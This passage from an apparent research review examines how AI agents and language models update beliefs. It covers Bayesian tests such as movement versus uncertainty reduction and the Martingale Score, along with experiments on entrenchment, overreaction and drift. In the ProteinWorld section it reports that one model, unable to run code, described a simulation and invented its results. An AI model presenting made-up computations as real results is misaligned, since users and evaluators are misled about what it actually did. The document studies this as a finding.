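Most of Molavi's assumptions make it easier to detect when an agent violates Bayes' theorem. An evaluator who must infer a single agent's beliefs from its actions can rule out even less. One useful test remains, which is whether the agent comes to believe in a possibility it had given zero probability. Ordinary updating can't produce that change, so if it happens, the agent's prior was probably missing a hypothesis.

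The theorem covers one round of evidence. A run contains many, but more rounds do not help much to tell the two errors apart if the agent may have any theory of how the rounds are connected. Suppose the agent thinks that 10% of first calls to an unchanged tool fail, but that network trouble persists, so that after one failure the next call fails 90% of the time. After the first failure, the agent's belief that the tool has changed rises from 1% to 8.3%. Every later failure is equally probable whether or not the tool has changed, so the belief stays at 8.3% however many calls fail. An observer would call this extreme entrenchment, but the agent is updating correctly given its theory.

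### Stronger assumptions, stronger tests

Economists who run experiments on belief have the same difficulty. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) points out that such experiments test both how people update and what they assume about the experiment. Without limits on those assumptions, "anything goes", and correct updating can produce even apparent overconfidence and excessively sticky beliefs. Experimenters can test for correct updating when the procedure restricts what subjects can reasonably assume, for example by generating the evidence during the experiment.

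Shmaya and Yariv use a fairly mild restriction. Agents may be wrong about how often each kind of evidence arises, but not about which kinds can arise. With two states, some evidence must then raise the belief and some must lower it, unless the belief never moves. Molavi's example fails this test because 80% and 100% are both above 50%.

A stronger assumption is that agents also know how often each kind of evidence arises. A Bayesian agent's average posterior must then equal its prior, which is called the martingale property. The agent may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction on average.

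| What the evaluator assumes about the agent's expectations | What Bayes' theorem then rules out | From 50%, a quarter go to 80% and the rest to 100% | From 50%, half go to 40% and half to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Believing what the prior excluded | Possible | Possible |
| It knows which kinds of evidence can arise | Every kind of evidence moving the belief the same way | Ruled out | Possible |
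| It also knows how often each kind arises | An average posterior that differs from the prior | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Each extra assumption lets the evaluator detect more updating errors, but if the assumption is false, the evaluator will mistake a prior error for an updating error.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a statistical test that requires only a record of beliefs. Let π be an agent's belief that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, with a subscript for the time. They define

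movement = the sum of (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)² over all steps

uncertainty = πₜ(1 − πₜ)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the belief is 50%, and it is zero when the agent is sure. Uncertainty reduction is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. For a Bayesian with correct expectations, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, over any period and for any source of evidence. An agent that changes its beliefs a lot without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and one that becomes very certain with little movement is probably underreacting.

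The proof takes two lines. For a single step, some algebra gives

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

The agent's current belief determines the first factor. The martingale property means the other factor averages zero for any current belief, so the product also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The belief starts at 25%. If the tosses land heads then tails, it rises to 50% and then falls to 0%, so its movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16, and the two sequences that begin with tails give 1/16 each. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

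Now suppose the courier's tool changes on 20% of mornings, and the agent's prior is also 20%. The first call of the morning fails 26% of the time. The table compares a Bayesian agent with the slow agent and with an overreacting agent that multiplies or divides its odds by 27.

| Agent | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success | Expected movement | Expected uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
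| Bayesian | 0.69 | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Slow | 0.43 | 0.077 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Overreacting | 0.87 | 0.009 | 0.144 | 0.124 |

An evaluator could estimate the last two columns from recorded beliefs without knowing that the tool fails 10% or 90% of the time, because the martingale property holds for every source of evidence.

The test still assumes that the agent's expectations are right. The martingale property concerns the average over what the agent expects to see, while an evaluator can only average over what happened. These averages agree if the agent is right about how often each kind of evidence arises, which normally requires the right prior as well. Augenblick and Rabin assume that the prior matches the true frequency.

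The assumption matters a great deal for an agent in new conditions. If the tool still changes on 20% of mornings but the Bayesian starts with a prior of 1%, its belief averages 2.2% after one call. Its movement exceeds its uncertainty reduction, so the test indicates overreaction even though the agent has updated perfectly. A slow agent with the same prior averages 1.01% after one call. It passes the test because the effects of its low prior and slow updating cancel out, leaving its movement almost equal to its uncertainty reduction.

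The test also detects nothing when a belief starts at 50%, because the factor 2πₜ − 1 is then zero. An agent that moved from 50% to 75% whatever happened would pass.

Too much movement is also much easier to prove than too little. If a belief starts at 50% and the question is eventually settled, a Bayesian's total movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time, so a single very jumpy record can be enough to reject correct updating. Too little movement in a single record is never enough. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he makes none, an observer's belief that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in daily steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. Across 200 such questions, all starting at 50%, total movement should average 50 and fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With 20 questions,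 the same method gives no lower limit. These bounds hold for any source of evidence and are very conservative. In practice, Augenblick and Rabin average over many steps and use an ordinary test of means, which they recommend only when total movement is at least 3.

They applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. An algorithm that estimates the chance of winning during baseball games had slightly too little movement. In neither case does the imbalance by itself show whether the fault was in the updating or in what the forecaster expected. (Random variation in reported beliefs also adds movement, which tests of language models have to correct for.)

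### What separates the two errors

An evaluator who controls the source of the evidence can calculate the correct posterior and compare the agent's belief with it. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) did this with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Each person started from even odds and saw one signal that was correct with a known probability p, so the correct posterior was p. People moved their beliefs too little when p was two-thirds or more and too far when it was below 60%, with the crossover at about 64%. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. On the paper's fitted curve, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by about 5.

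Earlier experiments had rarely used weak signals, and much of the literature had concluded that people generally underreact. An evaluator who tests an agent only on clear error messages could wrongly conclude the same about the agent. An agent that is slow to accept strong evidence may also overreact to weak evidence, such as a slightly delayed reply.

Controlling the evidence is not enough to tell the two errors apart if the agent has its own idea of where the evidence comes from. Asking the agent beforehand what it expects to come to believe can reveal that idea. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, distinguish retrospective bias, an error in interpreting evidence already received, from prospective bias, an error in anticipating what one will come to believe. They prove that if any model of the evidence fits both the agent's updating rule and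 its forecast of its own future beliefs, only one does. A model can fit only if the forecast beliefs average to the prior and the beliefs the agent thought possible are the ones that can arise.

This is enough to separate the slow agent from the misinformed one. Before the first call, the evaluator asks each how likely the call is to fail. The slow agent, which knows the true rates, answers 10.8%. The misinformed agent answers 25.5%. Both will go on to believe in a change at 2.94% after a failure and 0.34% after a success. Weighting these beliefs by each agent's own forecast gives

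misinformed agent: 0.255 × 2.94% + 0.745 × 0.34% = 1.00%

slow agent: 0.108 × 2.94% + 0.892 × 0.34% = 0.62%

The misinformed agent's average equals its prior, so it is updating correctly on false expectations. The slow agent's average differs from its prior, so its updating is incorrect under any model of the evidence that agrees with its own forecast. If the slow agent had instead predicted that a failure would take it to 8.3%, as Bayes' theorem requires, its actual move to 2.94% would reveal its updating error.

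The evaluator can also ask the agent for the likelihoods, meaning how often this call would fail if the tool had changed and how often it would fail if the tool had not. Wrong answers point to prior error. If the answers are right but the agent still reaches the wrong posterior, that suggests updating error, unless the agent doubts what it has been told.

Doubt of that kind leaves a trace of its own. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study an agent that follows Bayes' theorem but is unsure that the stated source really produced the evidence. Such an agent replaces the stated probability of a signal, σ, with

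τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

where τ is its degree of trust and ρ is the probability of the signal if the stated source is not the real one. In their example, a message asking for money means something different from a relative than from a distant acquaintance, even if both are twice as likely to ask when they are in need. Acquaintances hardly ever ask, so the message is probably a scam.

If an agent fully trusts a signal, only the ratio of the signal's probabilities affects its update, so the signal's rarity makes no difference. The same is true under the other faulty updating rules that Noor and Yang compare, so an evaluator can test for distrust by varying how rare the signal is. Suppose the courier agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its harness prints "request failed" whatever the tool does. After a failure, it multiplies its odds that the tool has changed by about 6.2 instead of 9. The evaluator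 then adds a rare warning that follows 0.9% of calls to a changed tool and 0.1% of calls to an unchanged one, which is again a ratio of 9. If the agent has the same 5% suspicion about the warning, it multiplies its odds by only 1.15, whereas the slow agent triples its odds after either signal.

An agent that departs from Bayes' theorem may not perform worse as a result. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating when the agent's model is wrong. For example, correct updating worsened the forecasts of the learner that could represent only two wrong coins, so a version that ignored every toss would forecast better. Fixing that version's updating before adding the missing hypothesis would make its forecasts worse.

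### Software and people

Software has its clearest advantage over people in repeated runs. Molavi's identical agents are an idealisation when the agents are people. An evaluator who has the same weights, memory, instructions and harness settings can start a thousand copies of an agent from the same point, give half of them a failed call and half a successful one, and see how each result changes the agent's beliefs. A person can't be reset to the state they were in before they saw a call fail. Evaluators can also use these resets to replay an incident.

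Copies also let an evaluator ask questions in advance without affecting the behaviour being observed. Asking a person how likely a call is to fail may prompt them to think harder when it does. With an agent, the evaluator can ask one copy, discard it, and observe another that was never asked. The questions are still needed, because Molavi's theorem already allows for an unlimited supply of identical agents, and even then almost any behaviour is consistent with Bayes' theorem.

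It is easy to ask either for likelihoods, but the answers are hard to interpret. A language model's stated failure rate may depend on the wording of the question, and the agent may act as if it believed something else. It helps to ask in several ways and to check whether the stated rates predict what the agent does next.

Evaluators can easily control the evidence in software, since they can set a simulated tool to fail at any rate they choose. Getting the agent to accept that rate may be harder than with a person, who can watch someone fill an urn with coloured balls and draw one. A tool-using language model typically gets a line of text reporting that the call failed, and any information it has about where that line came from is also text.

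## How do language models revise beliefs when the evidence is in front of them?

Updating is easiest to judge when the unknown fact stays fixed, the evidence accumulates in the model's input, and an evaluator can calculate the correct posterior. Researchers have tested language models in roughly these conditions, with conflicting results. Models update well from biased priors in some experiments, but in others they stay too close to their initial beliefs or overreact to new data.

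### Coin flips

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and with an open model, researchers can read these probabilities directly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) prompted small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B with text like "I flipped a coin and it landed on", then compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Across 50 wordings, every model favoured heads, some strongly.

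Gupta and colleagues found that telling the models how often the coin landed heads did little to correct this prior. Models without instruction training kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80% regardless of the stated frequency, and instruction-trained models did only slightly better. Showing the models a series of past flips worked much better. Three flips brought the forecasts clearly closer to the coin's true bias, although some gap remained even after 100. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that the errors came mainly from biased priors and that the updating was broadly Bayesian.

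The cause of the gap that remained after 100 flips is less clear. A prior about a coin has a strength as well as an average. A model that initially gives heads a 70% probability may behave as if it had already seen 7 heads in 10 flips, or 70 in 100. If it then sees 20 heads in 100 real flips, correct updating would lower its estimate to about 25% from the first prior and 45% from the second. With the second prior, the model would appear to update too little, although its only error is a strong, wrong prior. Its estimate before the first flip doesn't show how strong the prior is, so that estimate can't be used to tell a strong prior from a tendency to underweight evidence. Much of the paper's evidence about the updating rule comes from a coin whose bias changes halfway through, which is a different problem from estimating a fixed bias.

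### Finding out what a model expected

Evaluators cannot see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so they need another way to find a prior. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapt a method from psychology. In their illustration, they ask a model how long a random 20-year-old man will live, and it answers 65. They draw a random age between 1 and 65, get 51, and ask the same question about a 51-year-old. The model answers 78, so they draw an age between 1 and 78, and so on. If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, and the researchers generate each new age in the way the model assumes, the answers gradually stop depending on the starting age and become draws from the prior.

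They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each quantity. The answers settled after one round for coin flips, two for lifespans and 11 for film takings. The resulting priors resembled those psychologists had found in people. But the method assumes that the model updates like a Bayesian, so an evaluator can't use these priors to test whether it does.

A model's stated probabilities can also change without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation. The probabilities it gave the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. An evaluator who took the first reading as the prior and a later one as the posterior would mistake this drift for a response to evidence. A control run with the same number of questions and no new evidence would reveal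 the mistake.

Models' beliefs also differ from one conversation to the next. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that exploit inconsistent probabilities. If a model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, someone can sell it a bet on each for a total of 1.10 and pay out exactly 1 whatever happens. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they could construct such bets in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule of probability they tested. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

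An evaluator who asks one copy of an agent for its prior and another for its posterior may partly be measuring how much answers vary between conversations. Averaging over many copies and wordings reduces this problem. Asking both questions in one conversation instead may prompt the agent to keep its answers consistent.

### Comparing a model with its own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoid having to decide what the right prior is. They take the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior from the same model and check whether these agree. In one example, the text is about someone's favourite author. The prior odds compare how probable the model finds "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words. The likelihoods measure how probable it finds the statement that this person prefers "social observers"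 after the text has named each author. The posterior odds compare the two names again, once the statement comes first. If the model follows Bayes' theorem,

change in log odds = log of the likelihood ratio

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 such comparisons. In models from five families, all trained only to predict text, it ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion weights, and it rose fairly steadily with size.

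A correlation shows whether updates go in the right direction and in the right proportion to each other, but not whether they are large enough. The slow courier agent, which triples its odds when it should multiply them by 9, would score a perfect 1. Its error would show up in the gradient of the line relating actual to expected updates, which would be 0.5 because log 3 is half of log 9. The real models had gradients between 0.30 and 0.48, so they updated even less than the slow agent does. With a gradient of 0.30, evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by about 1.9.

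The measurement may explain part of this apparent entrenchment. Imran and colleagues found that the gradient was lower when the model assigned the evidence phrase a low probability, and they suggest that the rarity of these phrases may be responsible. A phrase's probability also depends on its wording, not just its meaning. This adds noise to the measured likelihoods, which are on the horizontal axis, and noise there flattens the fitted line.

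### Reasoning with no new evidence

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied models that reason in words before answering. Their measure tests the martingale property. Across many questions, they fit the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

and call M the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian with correct expectations, M is zero, because the starting belief does not predict the change. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which they call entrenchment. Suppose M is 0.1 and beliefs of 50% do not move on average. A belief of 80% will then rise to 83% at the next step of reasoning, and one of 20% will fall to 17%.

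The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of 18 M scores were slightly negative and none was clearly different from zero.

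He and colleagues say they tested only how models handle their internal reasoning, not how they respond to new external evidence. The courier agent would show this kind of entrenchment if it thought at length after one failed call and became steadily surer that the network was to blame, without making another call.

A positive score also does not show which of the two beliefs is wrong. A model that starts at a cautious 60%, when the material in its prompt justifies 80%, would score positive even if it ended at exactly 80%. The forecasts provide some evidence against excessive initial caution as the explanation, because higher scores went with lower accuracy. At a score of about 0.04, the fitted accuracy was worse than that of always answering 50%. Decisions about papers did not show the same relationship.

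### Overreaction in the laboratory

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested models that had relevant knowledge and also received new data. The models had to find the best candidate in a large set by choosing which experiments to run. In one task, each candidate was a combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. A model could test 50 of the 1,728 combinations, in ten batches of five. Chemists had already measured every combination, so the researchers could look up each result.

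They tested five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) on seven such datasets, which also covered proteins, short peptides, solar-cell materials and metal catalysts. They wrote three versions of the prompt to vary the models' priors. The full version named the reaction and every ingredient. The second generally replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept chemical properties such as size and charge. The third removed all the chemistry and presented the options as, for example, cars, animals and trees. A given choice led to the same experimental results in all three versions.

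Prior knowledge helped on average, but not reliably. Its benefit over the version without chemistry was equivalent to about one extra batch of experiments (95% interval −0.2 to 2.6 batches). With the full prompt, the models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell and peptide datasets, but on others they did worse than with no chemistry. No configuration clearly beat the average statistical method across all seven datasets.

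Scores like these cannot show whether a model failed because it relied on its chemical knowledge for too long or because it abandoned that knowledge too quickly. Akke and colleagues therefore measured the reasoning models' beliefs in two ways. For stated beliefs, GPT-5-mini read each reasoning trace and estimated the probability that the reasoning model assigned to each ingredient being in the best candidate. For action beliefs, they used the share of the proposed batch that contained each ingredient, smoothed to allow for the small numbers. The two measures correlated at 0.76. They left out the catalyst dataset because it was hard to assign beliefs to single ingredients there.

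**Correcting for noisy readings.** Errors in the judge's estimates make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Suppose an agent's belief in some claim stays at 50%, but the judge's readings are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. Each reading then has an error variance of 0.01, so each apparent move adds 0.02 to the total movement on average. Over ten steps that comes to 0.20, almost as much as the 0.25 that a Bayesian would need on average to get from 50% to certainty. The agent's uncertainty has not fallen, so comparing movement with uncertainty reduction wrongly indicates strong overreaction.

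The Martingale Score has the same fault. A reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, so high readings tend to fall and low ones to rise. For a rational agent, the fitted slope is then

−(error variance) ÷ (variance of true beliefs + error variance)

With the same errors, and true beliefs that vary across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2, when it should be zero.

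Akke and colleagues correct the slope using the reading from one step earlier. They divide that reading's covariance with the change in belief by its covariance with the current reading. The error in the earlier reading is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so on average it adds nothing to either covariance.

The correction for measured movement relies on consecutive moves sharing a reading. If the judge reads the second of three beliefs too high, the error raises the first measured move and lowers the second by the same amount. This makes the product of the two moves negative on average, by exactly the error variance. Multiplying that average by −2 gives the excess movement per step, which is then subtracted from the measured movement. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent. It also removes some true overreaction, because an agent that overshoots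 and then comes back also makes consecutive moves in opposite directions.

They tested both corrections on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' theorem exactly, with noise added to its reported beliefs. Before correction, its slope was −0.035 and its excess movement was 0.024, both indicating overreaction. After correction, they were 0.002 and −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed the problem while searching for bugs, although its proposed fix did not remove all the bias. The correction does not undermine He and colleagues' finding of entrenchment, because noise lowers the Martingale Score and their scores were positive.

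After correction, all five models still overreacted on every dataset in the belief analysis and with all three prompts. Their beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones, as though the first batch of data replaced most of their earlier expectations. Action beliefs gave the same result as stated beliefs.

Part of this may still be prior error. The tests assume that the agent's expectations are right, but an overconfident prior produces the same pattern as overreaction, because the agent starts with strong favourites and then loses confidence in them as data come in. The beliefs in these experiments were overconfident, although Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the judge caused this. The first update is therefore weak evidence of updating error. Later updates are better evidence, because by then excessive confidence in an ingredient largely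 reflects how the model interpreted earlier results. Results from the prompts without chemistry also suggest updating error, because those prompts gave the models little reason to have favourites.

The models also chose experiments that yielded little information. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces and usually acted on it, since 94% of their exploratory hypotheses concerned at least one ingredient that the model then tested. But they avoided the most informative candidates, those whose results were hardest to predict. A reasoning model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare its choices were, and correlated only weakly with how many untried ingredients it covered.

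Akke and colleagues call this "context-stickiness", because the models kept choosing candidates close to those already listed in their prompts. Adding a sentence that told the models to reduce uncertainty changed nothing. Giving them a statistical tool that reported each candidate's uncertainty closed about half the gap with methods designed to explore. When the researchers also removed the list of past results, the model could learn from the data only through the tool, and it favored uncertain candidates about as strongly as a standard exploring algorithm did. However, that version of the agent had fewer ways to override the tool, and its overall performance did not clearly improve.

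A model that overreacts to data can still keep a prior error if it explores poorly. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, with or without reasoning and tools. A model can overreact only to results it has seen, and if it seldom tests a ligand, it sees few results that could change its estimate of that ligand.

### What reasoning and code change

In Filbry and colleagues' ProteinWorld task, a model has to identify one of eight fictional proteins by choosing among six experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein and the exact distribution of every measurement, so any departure from the correct posterior is an updating error.

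Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian that chose its own experiments. In a small example with four proteins and an even prior, one measurement should have left one protein at 97% and another at 3%. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave 64% and 36%. It favoured the right protein, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 when the evidence supported 29 to 1. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct figures and matched the Bayesian over the full task. The remaining mistakes in reasoning models were arithmetic slips or answers cut short by a length limit. These models also kept rechecking correct results for thousands of tokens.

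A harder version of the task has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the usual solution is to estimate them by simulation. The table shows the probabilities Gemini 2.5 Pro gave after two experiments in an example with four proteins.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
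| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

When it could only reason, the model correctly identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, so it described the procedure and invented the results. When instructed not to simulate, it reasoned from averages and assigned zero probability to two hypotheses that were still possible. Under Bayes' theorem, no later experiment could raise those probabilities, so this updating error created missing hypotheses. Once the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the right answer. Gemma identified that it could not run code and used approximations instead of inventing results.

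Filbry and colleagues also played 20 Questions with the models and judged each one against its own likelihoods. Reasoning again helped a great deal, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) likewise spread the evidence over several conversation turns. Among seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights, the larger ones accumulated evidence better and occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior.

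### Training a model to update

Developers can also train models to update better. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

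One version of the model was trained on the flights that users actually preferred, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant has seen only a few choices. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' actual preferences and close to the one-third expected from guessing for the untrained model. Training on the recommendations probably worked better because nobody could infer the true answer early in a conversation, so training on that answer rewards lucky guesses, whereas the recommendations show what the evidence supports.

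The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity. The model trained on true answers had less accurate beliefs about the user than the Bayesian-trained model, and it did not fully use them in its recommendations. Transferring beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model improved its recommendations, but not to that model's level.

This training requires a task simple enough for someone to calculate the ideal recommendation. The courier agent's developers could calculate it for failed calls with known failure rates, but not for most of the changes an agent might meet.

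### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the model knew beforehand | Evidence | How researchers measured belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Little | Up to 100 coin flips | Token probabilities | Biased priors, broadly correct updating |
| Imran and colleagues | Everyday associations | One phrase | Token probabilities | Updates less than half the expected size |
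| He and colleagues | A great deal | Nothing new | A judge reading the reasoning | Entrenchment |
| Akke and colleagues | A great deal, or almost nothing | A few experimental results | A judge, and the model's choices | Overreaction |
| Filbry and colleagues (ProteinWorld) | The exact prior and likelihoods | Measurements | Probabilities the model gave | Poor without reasoning, often near exact with it |

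Akke and colleagues varied how much prior knowledge models had and found that they overreacted to new data at every level. Whether a model becomes entrenched seems to depend more on whether it has new data than on how much it already knows. The same model could grow more confident in an opinion while it has nothing new to consider, then abandon that opinion too readily when the first results arrive.

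Language models may also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as people do. Akke and colleagues cite card-drawing experiments in which language models did both. The examples here fit that pattern, since the models overreacted to a few results from a space of thousands of candidates, and Gemma without reasoning barely used the measurement that favoured one protein by 29 to 1. If the pattern is general, a courier agent that does not reason between calls may overreact to one vague "request failed" and underreact to a message that names the unknown field. But the protein example is a single case, and researchers have not tested the whole range of evidence on one set of current models.

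How well an agent appears to update can also depend on whether its beliefs are measured from its statements or its actions. The two agreed fairly well in the laboratory tasks, but they need not agree elsewhere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats acting on a stated belief and having beliefs that obey the rules of probability as separate requirements, and points out that an agent can meet the first without the second. Actions can also mislead. If an agent deliberately tries something different in every batch, the beliefs inferred from its actions will change a great deal even if its opinions hardly do.

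The coin-flip and coherence experiments used small models from 2025 or earlier, so their numbers are a poor guide to current agents. Reasoning settings also affect the results. Switching on reasoning took Gemma 4 31B from a badly wrong posterior to an exact one without any change to its weights. An evaluator should therefore test an agent with the reasoning settings and tools it will have in deployment.

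Newer models with reasoning still overreacted in the laboratory tasks, probably because those tasks require more than arithmetic. In ProteinWorld, the prompt states how likely each protein is to produce each measurement, but a model that sees one ligand do well in a real experiment has to judge for itself what this implies about hundreds of untested combinations. If it expects similar candidates to perform more alike than they do, it will infer too much from each result even if it follows Bayes' theorem perfectly. Its overreaction would then be a prior error about the evidence. An evaluator could check this by stating in the prompt how closely similar candidates usually perform. If the models accepted that information and stopped overreacting, the fault would lie in their prior expectations about the evidence.

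## How do language models cope when conditions change partway through?

Every observation adds to what an agent knows about an unknown fact, as long as that fact stays fixed. If the fact changes, some old observations become misleading, and the agent isn't told which ones. It has to infer that the fact has changed, often from a few failures that look like ordinary bad luck, and then give its earlier observations less weight.

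Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that keep their weights fixed and learn by trial and error from what is in their context. They argue that when the environment changes, such an agent mainly has to judge which parts of its context are still valid. That depends on what changed. If the courier company renames a field, the agent's record of successful calls is out of date, but its record of which customers want morning delivery is still accurate. If the shop decides that cheap delivery now matters more than fast delivery, the calls still work but the old preferences no longer apply. Evidence can also become valid again. An agent that deleted everything about the old field name would have to relearn it if the company brought the name back.

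### How a model can learn to discount old evidence

Most language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from earlier parts of their input. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analyse two simplified kinds of attention on a task that drifts. The model reads a series of examples, each consisting of several input numbers and one output, and then predicts the output for a new input. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, but the weights w change a little from one example to the next:

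wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + random noise

If γ is 0.95, the current weights contain only 36% of the weights from 20 examples ago, and the rest is noise added since.

Ordinary linear attention adds up what it extracts from the examples and counts them all equally. Gated linear attention keeps a running summary S and shrinks it at every step:

Sᵢ = λSᵢ₋₁ + contribution of example i

In gated attention, an example that is k steps old counts λᵏ times as much as the newest one, where the forgetting factor λ is at most 1. When λ = 1, gated attention is the same as ordinary attention. Qin and colleagues show that gated attention has lower error than ordinary attention on drifting tasks, both in training and on new prompts.

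Discounting older evidence would also help the courier agent that meets a renamed field at noon, after 20 successes. Without discounting, the agent needs 23 failures before it assigns a change a probability above 50%. If it multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.9 at each call, it needs nine failures, and it would still need only nine after a thousand successes.

Forgetting makes estimates less accurate when nothing changes. An agent that estimates the tool's failure rate with λ = 0.9 never has more than about 19 calls' worth of evidence. If the true rate is 10%, its estimate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, however long it runs. An agent that remembers everything is typically off by less than 1 point after 1,000 calls.

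A constant discount also can't adjust to a sudden change, so it is better suited to gradual drift. An agent that suspects a sudden change would do better to discard most of its history at that point, and otherwise keep it. Qin and colleagues use a single λ for the whole input to make the mathematics tractable, while full gated attention can compute a different one for each token. Their proof covers only one simplified layer, so it shows that attention can discount old evidence, but not whether any particular commercial model does.

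Whether a model learns such a discount depends on its training. Qin and colleagues train on prompts in which the weights drift, which rewards forgetting. Training on stable tasks rewards retaining old evidence, as with the small transformer in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026). In each round, four experts predict a yes-or-no outcome, the model makes its own prediction, and then it sees the answer. Each expert's accuracy stayed the same throughout a training sequence. The model could carry only one vector of numbers from round to round, and the researchers could read each expert's running total of mistakes from that vector. They estimated that the fraction of the old total surviving each round was 1.000, so the model had learned to forget nothing, which was correct for the sequences it trained on.

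They also tested the model on sequences in which the best expert switched every 10, 25 or 50 rounds. It had lower regret than multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that cuts an expert's weight by a constant factor after each mistake. This is weak evidence that the model can handle change, because it also beat the algorithm when one expert was dominant throughout. The model had learned to do the opposite of what bad experts advised, which multiplicative weights cannot do, and this may explain both results.

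The researchers also trained a version of the model on sequences for which multiplicative weights is exactly the right Bayesian method. In one of two training runs, the model reproduced the algorithm's predictions almost perfectly. Over 500 rounds its regret was 2.2 bits, compared with 2.0 for the algorithm. Then the researchers let an adversary choose each outcome after seeing the model's prediction. The algorithm's regret still can't exceed 2 bits, because it starts with an even prior over four experts, but the model's regret reached about 68 bits. The model had learned to imitate the algorithm only on the kind of data it had seen, so this is a prior error that comes from the training set.

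### Regret against long and short memories

Anand and colleagues gave the same prediction task to DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for 100 rounds at a time. They compared its mistakes with those of five simple strategies, which differ in how much of the past they use.

| Strategy | How it predicts | What a comparison with it isolates |
|---|---|---|
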